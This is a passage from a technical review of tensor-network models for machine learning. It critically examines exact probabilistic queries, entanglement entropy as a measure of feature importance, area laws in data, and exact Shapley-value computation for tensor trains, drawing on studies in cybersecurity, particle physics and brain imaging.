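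Applying those averages to the pooled data gives about 840 correct alarms and 2,800 false ones. The paper also reports a precision of 92.3%, which does not fit these figures if precision means, as it usually does, the share of alarms that are real. Aizpurua and colleagues conclude that the chain rivals autoencoders (neural networks that learn to compress and reconstruct their input) and generative adversarial networks, but they show the competing models' false-positive rates only in a graph.

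Their explanations consist mainly of probabilities for individual features. For example, the path of the program that started a process had an average probability of 0.87 in harmless events and 0.03 in attacks. An analyst could use this difference as a reason to check which program launched a suspicious process. In an example of a conditional probability, fixing feature 21 at 0 raises the probability of feature 1's most common value from 0.54 to 0.78. The example identifies both features only by number, so a reader learns that they are related but not what the relation means.

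The method for explaining a single alarm has a more serious problem. Aizpurua and colleagues look for feature values with low probability, and write the probability of the whole event as the product of these probabilities. That is correct only if the features are independent, and a chain is used because they are not. In the two-question example, the product is 0.25 for every combination, although the true values are 0.4 and 0.1. A "yes" followed by a "no" is unusual, but neither answer is unusual by itself, so checking the features one at a time would miss it.

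The chain itself can do better by giving the exact factorisation 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which attributes the surprise to the second answer given the first. Factorising from the other end would attribute it to the first answer instead, and averaging over all orders leads to Shapley values.

Aizpurua and colleagues also found that the model's single-feature probabilities differed somewhat from the frequencies in the data, which they attribute to correlations between features. But a perfectly fitted model would reproduce every feature's frequencies, however strongly the features were correlated. If the probabilities and frequencies refer to the same data, the difference means that the fit is imperfect. An analyst therefore learns little from the model's single-feature probabilities that counting would not show. The model is more useful for probabilities conditioned on several features at once, where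 few recorded events match the combination, but this also leaves little data to check its answer.

The study did not test whether its explanations identified the real signs of an attack or helped analysts work better. It left trials on three standard intrusion-detection data sets to future work.

Hohenfeld, Beuerle and Mounzer (*Explaining Anomalies with Tensor Networks*, 2025) extended the method to real-valued features and tree-shaped networks, using public data on heartbeats, satellite images and spam. They scored each model by the chance that it would rank a random anomaly as more anomalous than a random normal case. On held-out data, the chain scored 0.92, 0.89 and 0.83 on the three tasks, and the tree scored 0.96, 0.89 and 0.82. An isolation forest, a simple method based on random splits of the data, scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.88. The tensor networks had 1.5 to 2.5 times as many parameters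 as the comparison autoencoder, and the researchers used only small data sets because training took a lot of computation.

Hohenfeld and colleagues compared the 140 points of one abnormal heartbeat with the average and spread that the model predicted for each point. The points outside the predicted range included a sharp rise and reversal at the end, which the researchers recognised as a sign of a known arrhythmia, premature ventricular contraction. This is some evidence that the explanation was correct, though it comes from one example and no cardiologist assessed it. One could also calculate an average and spread for each point directly from normal recordings, without a tensor network.

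Hohenfeld and colleagues' spam example makes better use of the model. They fixed an email's normal-looking features and calculated the expected values of the suspicious ones in that context. For one feature, the expected value was outside the feature's normal range, so checking that feature alone would have flagged even the expected value as suspicious. They therefore advise checking features both individually and in context.

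### When the features have no names

An exact probability explains something only if a person knows what the features mean. In *Tensor Network for Anomaly Detection in the Latent Space*, Puljak, Pierini and Garcia-Saez (2025) searched for signs of new particles in simulated collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. Each event had two jets (sprays of particles), and an autoencoder reduced each jet to four numbers. A chain of eight cores with bond dimension 2 then learned the distribution of these numbers in ordinary events.

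On the same ranking measure, it scored over 97% for two of the three hypothetical signals. It scored 69.5% for the hardest, a type of graviton, where an earlier method based on quantum computing scored 47.6%, no better than guessing. Puljak and colleagues also report 75% for the autoencoder alone but don't name the signal, so it is unclear how much the chain added.

The only explanation this model offers is the probability of an event. One could calculate exact marginals for all eight inputs, but the inputs come from a neural network, an autoencoder, and correspond to no known physical quantity. The study did not try to interpret them, and the chain's exactness does not extend to the autoencoder.

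The label "explainable" does not always refer to exact probabilities, as an earlier study of film reviews shows. In *Explainable Natural Language Processing with Matrix Product States*, Tangpanitanon, Mangkang and colleagues (2021) trained a recurrent neural network that multiplies its memory by each new word. Such a network is equivalent to a chain that repeats the same core at every word. The network classified reviews as positive or negative with 90.5% accuracy, ranking 21st of 35 on a public list.

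This network estimates only the probability that a review is positive, so it cannot give the probability of a word given the others. Tangpanitanon and colleagues based their explanation on an entropy across the middle of the chain and on how far apart the network placed opposites such as "boring" and "interesting". As the network grew beyond a certain size, the entropy fell while accuracy rose slightly, and they concluded that good representations of words mattered more than long memory. This finding is useful for understanding the model in general, but it does not explain why any particular review was classified as negative, and they did not test the explanation on readers. Valverde and colleagues nevertheless cite the text and cybersecurity studies together as successful examples of interpretation.

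### Other models that answer the same queries

Unlike most neural networks, Bayesian networks can calculate marginals, so they are a harder comparison for tensor networks. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables in which each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. If the graph is a chain or a tree, exact queries take little computation, for much the same reason as in a tensor network. The two-question example needs one table with 0.5 for each first answer and another with 0.8 for agreement. A person can read the 0.8 directly from the second table, but would have to contract a Born machine's cores and square the result to get it.

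Hidden Markov models are tensor-network chains whose cores contain no negative numbers, and each bond value is a hidden state with its own probability. *Expressive power of tensor-network factorizations for probabilistic modeling* (2019) proves that some distributions require a hidden Markov model far larger than the equivalent Born machine, while others require a far larger Born machine.

Probabilistic circuits generalise these models. A circuit combines simple functions of single features through layers of weighted sums and products. It can compute marginals in time proportional to its size if the inputs to each sum cover the same features and the inputs to each product cover separate ones. *On the Relationship Between Monotone and Squared Probabilistic Circuits* (Wang and Van den Broeck, 2024) compares circuits with non-negative weights to circuits that allow negative weights and square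 the result, as a Born machine does. Each type can be exponentially smaller than the other, depending on the distribution. One example is a distribution over lists of yes/no answers in which each list, read as a binary number, has probability proportional to that number plus one. A small non-negative circuit can represent this distribution, but every squared circuit of the kind the paper studies needs exponentially many parts.

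Squaring also makes the parts harder to interpret. In a non-negative model, the probability of an event is a sum of contributions from the hidden states, so one can ask how much each state contributed. Wang and Van den Broeck note that this reading "becomes tricky" after squaring, and the two-question example shows why. In canonical form, its two bond values contribute √0.9/2 and √0.1/2 to the amplitude when the answers agree. When they differ, the second contribution changes sign. The probabilities are therefore

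$$P(\text{yes, yes}) = 0.225 + 0.025 + 0.15 = 0.4$$

$$P(\text{yes, no}) = 0.225 + 0.025 - 0.15 = 0.1$$

The squares of the separate contributions are the same in both cases. Without the cross term of ±0.15, every combination would have a probability of 0.25 and the answers would look independent. The answers are related only because the contributions of the two bond values reinforce or cancel each other, so the probability can't be divided between the two values.

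Exact queries are thus a good reason to choose a Born machine over an autoencoder, but not over a Bayesian network or a probabilistic circuit. The applied studies name autoencoders, adversarial networks, isolation forests and quantum methods as baselines, none of which would answer the same queries exactly.

### What an exact answer leaves out

The conditional probability of 0.8 is a fact about the model's behaviour. Reversing the sign of one amplitude in the example leaves this value unchanged, and a Bayesian network or a printed list of the four probabilities also gives 0.8. Knowing the value is therefore not enough to tell which mechanism produced it or how the cores compute it.

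For two questions, it is reasonable to say that a person who knows a model's behaviour in every case does not need to know its mechanism. But if the 23 features in the cybersecurity study had only two values each, and one could fix each feature at either value or leave it free, one could request the probabilities of 3²³, or about 94 billion, different events. Although each answer would be exact, someone would still have to decide which probabilities to request and find a pattern in the results.

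Users can also mistake conditional probabilities for causal effects. Fixing asthma at "yes" in the pneumonia model gives the risk for patients who have asthma, not the effect of asthma on that risk.

Some researchers have therefore tried to define each core in terms of the data, which ordinary training does not do. *Modeling Sequences with Quantum States* (2019) starts with amplitudes equal to the square roots of observed frequencies and splits each sequence into a beginning and an end. The reduced density matrix of the beginnings has a large entry for two beginnings that often share endings. Its eigenvectors summarise these relations, and *At the Interface of Algebra and Statistics* (2020) shows how to build a chain from them, one core at a time.

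The definition need not match a concept that people use. In the two-question example, the matrix $\rho_1$ has eigenvectors proportional to (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first combines "yes" and "no" equally, and the second subtracts one from the other. A person describing the same data would instead separate those who answered "yes" from those who answered "no".

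## Entanglement entropy as a measure of feature importance

Several groups use entanglement entropy, computed from reduced density matrices, to explain what a trained tensor network has learned. In physics, entanglement means dependence between the parts of a quantum state. The formula uses only a table of amplitudes, so it applies equally to a model of images or hospital records. Researchers have used it to rank features, discard pixels and judge which networks suit which data.

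### Entropy of a cut, a feature and a pair

Divide the features into two groups, A and B. Write the table as a matrix with a row for every combination of answers in A and a column for every combination in B, and scale it so that the squared entries add up to 1. The squares of its singular values $\lambda_\alpha$ then also add up to 1, and the entanglement entropy across the cut is

$$S(A) = -\sum_\alpha \lambda_\alpha^2 \ln \lambda_\alpha^2$$

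If only one singular value is non-zero, the entropy is 0 and the table is a product of one part for A and one for B. The entropy is higher when more singular values are non-zero and when they are closer to equal. For a chain in canonical form, the calculation takes almost no extra work, because the singular values at each bond are already available.

The earlier two-question model has amplitudes of √0.4 where the answers agree and √0.1 where they differ. Its squared singular values are 0.9 and 0.1, so its entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.33. The maximum for two yes/no questions is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

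Single-feature entropy is the entropy across a cut that separates one feature from everything else. One can compute it from the feature's reduced density matrix $\rho_i$:

$$S_i = -\mathrm{Tr}(\rho_i \ln \rho_i)$$

The entropy of feature $i$ uses the eigenvalues of $\rho_i$ in place of the $\lambda_\alpha^2$ above. A feature encoded as a vector of two numbers has a 2×2 $\rho_i$, so its entropy cannot exceed ln 2.

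Quantum mutual information measures the relation between two particular features:

$$I(i\!:\!j) = S_i + S_j - S_{ij}$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the joint entropy of the pair. In the two-question model nothing lies outside the pair, so $S_{ij} = 0$ and the mutual information is twice the entropy of either feature, about 0.65. In the "all answers agree" table for three questions, every feature and every pair has entropy ln 2, so the mutual information of any two features is also ln 2.

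Classical mutual information has the same formula but uses the ordinary entropies of the probabilities instead. For the two-question model it is about 0.19.

### Bond dimension as a limit on entropy

A bond of dimension $m$ allows at most $m$ non-zero singular values. For a given $m$, the entropy is largest when they are all equal, so that each $\lambda_\alpha^2$ is $1/m$. The sum is then $\ln m$, which gives

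$$S \le \ln m$$

*Mutual Information Scaling for Tensor Network Machine Learning* (Convy, Huggins and colleagues, 2021) extends the limit on entropy to other networks. If a cut passes through $n$ bonds of dimension $m$, the entropy across it is at most $n \ln m$.

The entropy across the middle of the ten-question chain, which has bond dimension 4, can therefore reach only ln 4 ≈ 1.39. An arbitrary table for ten questions needs a bond dimension of 32, so its entropy can reach ln 32 ≈ 3.47. Stoudenmire and Schwab used a bond dimension of 120 for MNIST, which gives a limit of ln 120 ≈ 4.79.

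This makes bond dimension a natural measure of a model's complexity, but a crude one, because the modeller usually sets it before training and the trained model may use little of what it allows. $e^S$ estimates how many bond values the model effectively uses. For the two-question model, it is about 1.4, although the bond dimension is 2.

The gap can be much larger in practice. In *Quantum-inspired Machine Learning on high-energy physics data*, Felser, Trenti and colleagues (2020) trained a tree network with a bond dimension of 200, then dropped the smallest singular values. Reducing the bond dimension to 10 cut the number of parameters from 51,501 to 1,311, and accuracy was still about 70%. Judging the original network by its bond dimension would have greatly overestimated its complexity.

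### The area law

The area law, under which a region's entanglement entropy grows with its boundary, holds for the lowest-energy states of many systems whose particles interact only with their neighbours. In a random state, the entropy grows with the region's volume.

Cutting a chain of particles creates a boundary of a single point, however long the chain, so the entropy levels off and a modest bond dimension is enough. On a square grid, a patch with sides of length $L$ has a boundary of length $4L$. A PEPS grid has one bond of dimension $m$ across each unit of this boundary, so it can hold an entropy of up to $4L \ln m$, which grows in proportion to the boundary, as the area law requires.

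A chain that winds through an image has only one bond between the top half and the bottom half, so with a fixed bond dimension it cannot capture entropy that grows with the length of the boundary. If each of the 28 pixels along that boundary contributed just 0.5 to the entropy, the total would be 14, and the bond would need a dimension of at least $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million.

Researchers apply the area law to data because neighbouring pixels depend on each other more than distant ones do. If images obey the law, a grid of tensors should describe them efficiently. But in physics the law rests on interactions being local, and dependencies in data may not be local. Lu, Kanász-Nagy and colleagues (2021) point out in *Tensor networks and efficient descriptions of classical data* that language has no comparable notion of locality. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a data set obeys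 an area law, and the entropy of a trained model is a poor way to do so.

### Equal probabilities, different entropies

Consider two Born machines for two yes/no questions, with the amplitudes

$$\Psi_1 = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Psi_2 = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Every entry in both tables squares to 1/4, so both models give the same probability distribution, that of two independent fair coin flips.

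$\Psi_1$ has identical rows, so it has a single non-zero singular value and an entropy of 0. $\Psi_2$ has perpendicular rows of equal length, so it has two singular values of $1/\sqrt{2}$ and an entropy of ln 2, the maximum. The quantum mutual information is 0 for the first model and 2 ln 2 for the second, while the classical mutual information is 0 for both.

The data distribution thus does not determine entanglement entropy. Two models could fit the same data perfectly, yet an analyst relying on entropy would conclude that the features were unrelated in one and as closely related as possible in the other. Maximum-likelihood training alone gives no reason to prefer either model.

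The discrepancy grows with the number of features. If ten independent coin flips are paired, the first with the sixth, the second with the seventh and so on, and $\Psi_2$ is used for every pair, the entropy across the middle of the chain is 5 ln 2, the highest possible. The chain then needs a bond dimension of 32 to represent data that a chain of bond dimension 1 could represent exactly.

Convy and colleagues show, however, that the entropy across a cut is at least as large as the classical mutual information. In the two-question model, the entropy is 0.33 and the mutual information is 0.19. A model that reproduces dependence in the data must therefore have some entropy, but entropy in the model does not imply dependence in the data. The proof requires any two different values of a feature to be encoded as perpendicular vectors. The cosine-and-sine feature map doesn't do this for grey pixels,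 so the inequality is only a rule of thumb for them.

With grey pixels, the sign in $\Psi_2$ also affects the model's outputs. If both pixels are halfway between white and black, $\Psi_1$ gives a score of 1 and $\Psi_2$ gives 0.5. Entropy depends on a model's response to all possible inputs, and almost all possible images look like random noise. It gives no special weight to images that resemble the training data. In *Entangled q-Convolutional Neural Nets*, Anagiannis and Cheng (2021) trust the probabilities their classifier assigns to whole images only where they resemble the training data.

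### Choosing features for a classifier

The argument for ranking features by entropy is that a feature entangled with nothing else in the model can hardly matter. Whether this is right depends on how one treats the label. Suppose a single yes/no feature decides between two classes, with weights (1, 0) for class A and (0, 1) for class B. If entropy is computed separately for each class, the feature has nothing to be entangled with, so its entropy is zero even though it decides every prediction. If the label is treated as another index, the weights form a multiple of the 2×2 identity matrix, and the feature's entropy is ln 2.

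This also happens in models of real images. In *Entanglement and tensor networks for supervised image classification*, Martyn, Vidal and colleagues (2020) trained an MNIST classifier in which the table for each digit was a product of one vector per pixel. Every pixel had zero entropy within each digit's table, but the model still classified 91.1% of test images correctly.

When the label is included, a feature with zero entropy is safe to discard. It multiplies the score of every class by the same factor, so it cannot change which score is largest. Felser and colleagues use this argument to justify dropping such features.

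High entropy does not imply that a feature, or a combination of features, is important, although they also argue that it does. We can extend the example with two more yes/no features, multiplying both classes' scores by −1 when both new answers are "no" and by 1 otherwise. Each new feature has the maximum entropy of ln 2, because the two are entangled with each other. But neither can affect the prediction, because the predicted class is the one whose score is larger in magnitude. The quantum mutual information between a feature and the label is 2 ln 2 for the deciding feature and 0 for each new one, so it distinguishes them where entropy does not.

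Some experiments suggest that high entropy is still a useful heuristic. In *Entanglement-guided architectures of machine learning by quantum tensor network* (2018), Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained chains to classify images and discarded the features with low entropy. After a cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, they needed only about a tenth as many features. In *Entanglement-Based Feature Extraction by Tensor Network Machine Learning* (2021), Liu, Li and colleagues kept a tenth of the pixels in MNIST images, and test accuracy fell by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

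However, MNIST is an easy test of pixel selection. The digits occupy roughly the middle 20×20 pixels of a 28×28 image, so almost half of each image is blank border that any sensible method would discard first. To show that entropy improves on simpler methods, one would need to compare it with one, such as keeping the pixels that vary most across images.

Single-feature entropy also gives one number per feature for the whole model, so it can't explain an individual prediction. In *Unsupervised Recognition of Informative Features via Tensor Network Machine Learning*, Bai, Tang and Ran developed a version that can, based on how the entropy varies for a given sample. They tested it on images of stripes, digits, clothing and nerve cord, and report that these variations identify the features critical to recognising the sample.

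### A test on particle jets

Felser and colleagues offer the most informative test of feature selection. Their task was to tell whether a particle jet in the LHCb experiment at CERN came from a b quark or its antiparticle. They had about 700,000 simulated jets, each described by 16 features: the jet's total charge, plus the charge, relative momentum and distance from the jet's axis for each of five kinds of particle.

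The tree network matched an ordinary neural network with three hidden layers. Both models could leave uncertain jets unclassified. The tree network classified 54.5% of jets and was correct on 70.56% of those, compared with 55.3% and 70.49% for the neural network.

Felser and colleagues combined two measures to select features. Entropy indicated how strongly the model used a feature, and the correlation between two features indicated whether one was redundant. The total charge and the kaon's momentum and distance had the highest entropies. The eight features they selected were all three muon features, all three kaon features, the pion's charge and the total charge.

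They then trained new models on each half of the features. The model with the selected eight lost less than one percentage point of accuracy and made predictions 5.5 times faster in that run. The model with the other eight was right only about 52% of the time, close to guessing. A slower, independent analysis of the five particle types agreed with the selection.

The experiment is good evidence that the selection kept the important features, because it measured the effect of removing features rather than relying on how plausible the list looked. It is weaker evidence for entropy in particular, because the correlations also influenced the choice and physicists already used the muon's charge to classify such jets. The experiment also compared only two of the 12,870 ways to choose eight features out of sixteen. Comparisons with selections made at random or by a standard method would show how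 much the entropies contributed.

Other particle physicists have had the same idea. The review *Quantum computing for data analysis in high energy physics* (2022) describes a network for recognising jets from top quarks. The network's entropy reflected correlations in the input and could guide the removal of redundant features.

### Entropy in a study of brain scans

Pomarico, Magnifico and colleagues (August 2026) applied single-feature entropy to psychiatric diagnosis in *A Tensor Network Framework for Interpretable Graph Analysis of Brain Networks*. They used brain scans of 128 people with schizophrenia, 128 with bipolar disorder and 127 healthy controls. For each disorder, they trained chains to distinguish patients from controls by the amount of grey matter in 30 brain regions, and repeated the experiment with 15 random splits of the data.

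The chains' median accuracy was 67% for schizophrenia and 65% for bipolar disorder. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, scored 71% and 59%. The researchers reported each chain's accuracy at its best point during training, which overstates the chains' accuracy if they used the test data to find that point.

Twelve regions were stable for schizophrenia, meaning that Boruta, a separate feature-selection method, chose them in all 15 splits. The five regions that were stable for bipolar disorder were all among these twelve. This selection did not use the tensor network or its entropies.

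Pomarico and colleagues then compared how much the entropies and Shapley values of the stable regions varied between splits. A Shapley value is a feature's contribution to an output, averaged over all orders in which features could be added. The Shapley values varied more than the entropies. The comparison doesn't cover whether the two measures rank the regions in the same order, and entropy offers little basis for ranking them because it was large and "broadly uniform" across regions.

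The researchers treat entropy's greater stability as an advantage, but the comparison is unfair. They calculated the entropies from the chains and the Shapley values from XGBoost, so the two measures came from different models. Entropy also has a maximum of ln 2 (about 0.69), and a measure that stays near its maximum for every region will vary little whether or not it is informative.

They also interpret the uniformly high entropies as a sign that the model has integrated all the selected regions, and therefore as support for Boruta's selection. But a chain with random cores can have high single-feature entropies before training. In the runs that the paper describes in detail, the chain had a bond dimension of 400, which allows more than four million parameters, and the training data came from only about 200 people. Some of the entropy may therefore be left over from the random initialization.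 Comparing the trained chains with untrained ones, and the stable regions with the rest of the 30, would help to show whether the entropies support the selection.

Pomarico and colleagues caution that the entropies are "properties of the learned representation" and do not directly measure anything in the brain. They add that entropy reflects how far a feature is integrated into that representation, while Shapley values reflect its contribution to the output. By their account, entropy does not measure importance in the sense a doctor would probably assume.

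For their main results, they treated correlations between pairs of regions in the trained chain as a network and looked for its hubs. These included Heschl's gyrus (part of the auditory cortex), the insula and several frontal regions. The hub measures varied less than the Shapley values. According to the researchers, this is because the measures depend on pairwise correlations in the data, which change little from one sample to another. If that is right, correlations computed directly from the scans might be just as stable and would make a useful control.

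### How much entanglement a classifier needs

Earlier work on images focused more on the total amount of entanglement than on ranking features. In *Machine Learning by Unitary Tensor Network of Hierarchical Tree Structure*, Liu, Ran and colleagues (2017) trained a tree network to recognise each MNIST digit and measured the entropy between the two halves of the image. The values were around 1, and they concluded that the classifiers were only slightly entangled. They also suggested that entropy measures how much one part of an image reveals about the rest, but the coin-flip example shows that this does not hold in general.

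The low values are also less surprising because the network's structure limited the entropy to at most ln 9 ≈ 2.2, whatever the images contained. The researchers used bond dimension 3 for this measurement, and two bonds led from each half of the image to the top of the tree.

Martyn and colleagues considered whether a successful classifier had learned the "sum of images", obtained by adding up the vectors $\Phi(\mathbf{x})$ of all the training images of a digit. This sum classifies images reasonably well by itself. But when they cut it into top and bottom halves, they found about as many singular values as images, all nearly equal. For 1,280 images of the digit 3, a chain would have needed a bond dimension of roughly 1,280 to represent the sum accurately. Stoudenmire and Schwab had classified the digits successfully with 120, so their chain must have learned something very different.

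Convy and colleagues explain why the sum is so entangled. The overlap between two images' vectors is a product of one factor per pixel. If the factors average 0.95, the overlap for a half-image of 392 pixels is about two in a billion. Almost any two images are therefore nearly perpendicular, and the entropy of a sum of $N$ images is close to $\ln N$, so it measures the number of training images rather than their content.

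Martyn and colleagues also tested over what distance pixels need to be entangled. They divided each image into small blocks and made each digit's table a product of parts, one per block, so that pixels in different blocks could not be entangled.

| Block size | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 93.07% | 91.10% |
| 2×2 | 99.97% | 94.69% |
| 3×3 | 99.93% | 95.47% |
| 4×4 | 99.98% | 95.42% |

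Entanglement within blocks of four pixels was thus enough to fit the training images almost perfectly. But the models generalised poorly, and even a modified version reached only 96.2% accuracy on test images, compared with 99.03% for Stoudenmire and Schwab's chain. Martyn and colleagues suspected that the training method was the cause and suggested that long-range entanglement may be unnecessary. The results are equally consistent with long-range entanglement helping a model to generalise.

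Anagiannis and Cheng tracked entropy during training. Their q-CNN resembles a convolutional neural network, which applies the same weights at every position in an image. However, it combines neighbouring positions by multiplication, which gives the whole network a tensor-network form. It reached 97% test accuracy on MNIST and 89% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The entropy between halves of the image was almost zero at the start and fluctuated for about ten epochs (passes through the training data), then rose steadily as the loss fell. Across many runs, networks with lower loss tended to have higher entropy.

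Anagiannis and Cheng take this as a sign that the network needs to learn the entanglement to perform well. But the relation was weaker for the loss on test images, and they attribute part of the rise to overfitting. Entropy and training loss may be related only because both change the longer a network trains.

By contrast, the entropy of the brain-scan chains began high and collapsed when the chains began to classify new patients better, after roughly 60 to 110 training sweeps for schizophrenia and 120 to 170 for bipolar disorder. Pomarico and colleagues liken this to grokking, in which a model starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. Several of the same researchers had earlier described the phenomenon in *Grokking as an entanglement transition in tensor network machine learning* (Pomarico, Monaco and colleagues, 2025).

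Initialisation probably explains much of the difference. The q-CNN began with almost no entanglement and had to build it up, whereas the chains began with random cores and had more entanglement than they needed. A rise or fall in entropy is therefore hard to interpret as progress without knowing how the model was initialised.

### Measuring the data instead

Two groups avoided these problems in 2021 by estimating the classical mutual information between parts of the data. Mutual information depends only on the probabilities, so it is zero for independent coin flips however a model represents them. It can help researchers choose a network before training, but it cannot explain what a particular trained model does. It is also hard to estimate, because no data set contains more than a tiny fraction of the possible images.

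Convy and colleagues turned the estimation into a classification task. They cut a square patch from the centre of each image and trained a neural network to distinguish real images from composites, in which the patch came from one image and the surroundings from another. With equal numbers of each, the log-odds that an ideal network gives for "real" are

$$\ln \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}$$

where $a$ is the patch and $b$ its surroundings. The average of this quantity over real images is the mutual information. On artificial data with a known answer, the method generally recovered how the mutual information grew with the patch, though it often underestimated the amount.

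For 700,000 small photographs from the Tiny Images collection, the estimate grew roughly in proportion to the side of the patch up to about 18 pixels, as an area law predicts. The result for MNIST was unclear. Convy and colleagues also fitted a Gaussian distribution to each data set, which captures only relations between pairs of pixels. This supported an area law for the photographs and for smaller patches of the MNIST images. The Gaussian values were also about five times as high, so the neural network had missed most of the mutual information. One widely used type of estimator would need on the order of 10²¹ photographs to measure it properly.

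Lu and colleagues used three estimators of mutual information and checked whether their results agreed. One predicts each pixel from those before it and derives entropies from the predictions. Another trains a neural network to maximise a lower bound on the mutual information. The third uses the distance between each example and its nearest neighbours to estimate how densely the data are packed. They rescaled some of the results to a common height, so the comparison covers how the mutual information grows, not its absolute size.

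They found something close to an area law for MNIST, after randomly shifting the digits so that the blank borders did not distort the result. For Fashion-MNIST and the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the mutual information between top and bottom never levelled off as an area law requires. If that pattern holds for larger images, even a grid of tensors would need larger bonds as the images grew. The two groups reached different conclusions about small photographs, but they used different image collections, and their estimators are least reliable where the mutual information is high.

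Lu and colleagues found that in Wikipedia articles, the mutual information between the beginning of a passage and the rest grew as the beginning's length to the power 0.82. This is close to a volume law, and they concluded that chains are unsuitable for long texts. Yet the chain that Tangpanitanon and colleagues trained classified film reviews well. The two results are compatible because deciding whether a review is positive requires much less information than reproducing the probabilities of all its words. The mutual information in a text therefore does not determine the bond dimension that a classifier needs.

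## Exact Shapley values

Entropy describes a whole model, but people often want an explanation of a single prediction. A widely used method divides the prediction among the features according to their Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to share the proceeds of a cooperative game. Calculating these values exactly takes too much computation for most models, but it is provably feasible for tensor trains. Few other interpretability claims about tensor networks have been proved.

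### Averaging over every order

Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The simplest way to make a feature absent is to replace its value with one from a fixed reference input, the baseline. With $n$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the features in $S$. The weight is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$, so $\phi_i$ is the average of this change over all orderings.

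The function $f = 2x_1 + x_1x_2$, evaluated at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), outputs 0 with no features present, 2 with only $x_1$, 0 with only $x_2$ and 3 with both. Adding $x_1$ first raises the output by 2, and then adding $x_2$ raises it by 1. Adding $x_2$ first leaves the output at 0, and then adding $x_1$ raises it by 3. The Shapley values are the averages over these two orders, $\phi_1 = (2+3)/2 = 2.5$ and $\phi_2 = (1+0)/2 = 0.5$.

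The two values add up to 3, the difference between the prediction and the baseline output. The term $2x_1$ counts entirely towards the first feature, and the two features share the interaction $x_1x_2$ equally. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov et al., 2026) explains that Shapley values are the only attributions that always add up to this difference, treat interchangeable features equally, assign zero to a feature that never changes the output, and are linear, meaning that the attributions for a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the attributions for each game.

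Shapley interaction indices extend Shapley values to groups of features. For a pair, the index averages how much one feature's effect changes when the other is present. In the example, the index is (3 − 0) − (2 − 0) = 1.

### Summing over subsets by contraction

With 30 features, the formula sums over about 537 million subsets for each feature. Sampling subsets gives an estimate, but no known method computes the exact sum efficiently for neural networks in general. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) point out in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* that the problem is intractable even for a single neuron with yes/no inputs and a sigmoid output (an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1).

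A chain has a shortcut. Let $X_i$ be the matrix that core $i$ gives for the value being explained and $B_i$ the matrix it gives for the baseline value. Then $v(S)$ is a product of $n$ matrices, with $X_i$ for each present feature and $B_i$ for each absent one. Now imagine that each feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, which makes all orders equally likely. When feature $u$ arrives at time $t$, each other feature is already present with probability $t$, independently of the rest. Its average contribution is therefore

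$$\phi_u = \int_0^1 \Bigl[\prod_{i<u}\bigl(tX_i + (1-t)B_i\bigr)\Bigr]\,(X_u - B_u)\,\Bigl[\prod_{i>u}\bigl(tX_i + (1-t)B_i\bigr)\Bigr]\,dt$$

For each $t$, one pass along the chain covers every subset, as with the earlier exact sums. The example factorises as $x_1(2+x_2)$, so its cores are the single numbers $X_1 = 1$, $B_1 = 0$, $X_2 = 3$ and $B_2 = 2$. The first feature gets $\int_0^1 (2+t)\,dt = 2.5$ and the second gets $\int_0^1 t\,dt = 0.5$, as before.

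The integrand is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $n-1$, so a standard integration rule can compute the integral exactly from $n/2$ values of $t$, rounded up, which is 15 for 30 features. Mohammadi and colleagues apply this rule to models that are products of one factor per feature, or sums of such products. Their exact calculation took about five minutes per explanation on a graphics processor for a survival model with 396,065 features. They warn that recovering the polynomial's coefficients instead can greatly amplify rounding errors.

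### The theorems for tensor trains

Marzouk and colleagues study a more general problem, in which absent features take random values from a background distribution $P$ instead of one baseline:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim P}\bigl[M(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here $M$ is the model, $x_S$ contains the actual values of the present features, and $x'_{\bar S}$ contains random values for the absent ones. This is the marginal, or interventional, version of SHAP, the usual name for Shapley values applied to predictions. Each feature must have a finite number of values, and both the model and the background distribution must be tensor networks.

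Marzouk and colleagues give an exact procedure for networks of any shape but also prove that the problem is #P-hard in this general case. If the model and the background are both tensor trains, the running time is polynomial in the number of features and the size of the cores. To prove this, they build a third tensor train that holds the Shapley weights. At each feature, a small tensor passes the model either the actual value or one from the background. Contracting these pieces feature by feature gives a single tensor train that contains the Shapley values of every feature for every possible input.

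The problem is also in the complexity class NC², so polynomially many processors can solve it in time that grows at most as the square of the logarithm of the input size. They can multiply neighbouring cores in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. A chain of 784 cores needs ten such rounds.

A polynomial-time computation can still be slow. The combined chain's bond dimension is the product of the model's bond dimension, the background's, and a factor of up to $n^2$ for the weights. With 30 features and a bond dimension of 10 for both model and background, it can reach 90,000. Many of the entries are zero, and handling one feature at a time reduces the computation, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will run quickly in practice. The paper's main text contains proofs but no experiments.

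The result also covers decision trees, tree ensembles, linear models and linear recurrent networks, because they convert efficiently to tensor trains. Some of these already had polynomial-time methods. For those, the result adds fast parallel computation and a wider choice of backgrounds. A tensor train can represent a background of independent features, a list of recorded examples, a Markov or hidden Markov model, or a Born machine.

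Marzouk and colleagues also apply the method to binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. The problem is hard even with one hidden layer, but it can be solved in polynomial time if the width is fixed. Converting a network of width $W$ into a tensor train takes time proportional to $R^W$, multiplied by a polynomial in the other sizes, where $R$ bounds how many inputs must agree with a neuron's weights before it switches on. With $R = 10$, this factor is 100,000 for a width of 5 and 10⁵⁰ for a width of 50, so the method helps only with narrow networks.

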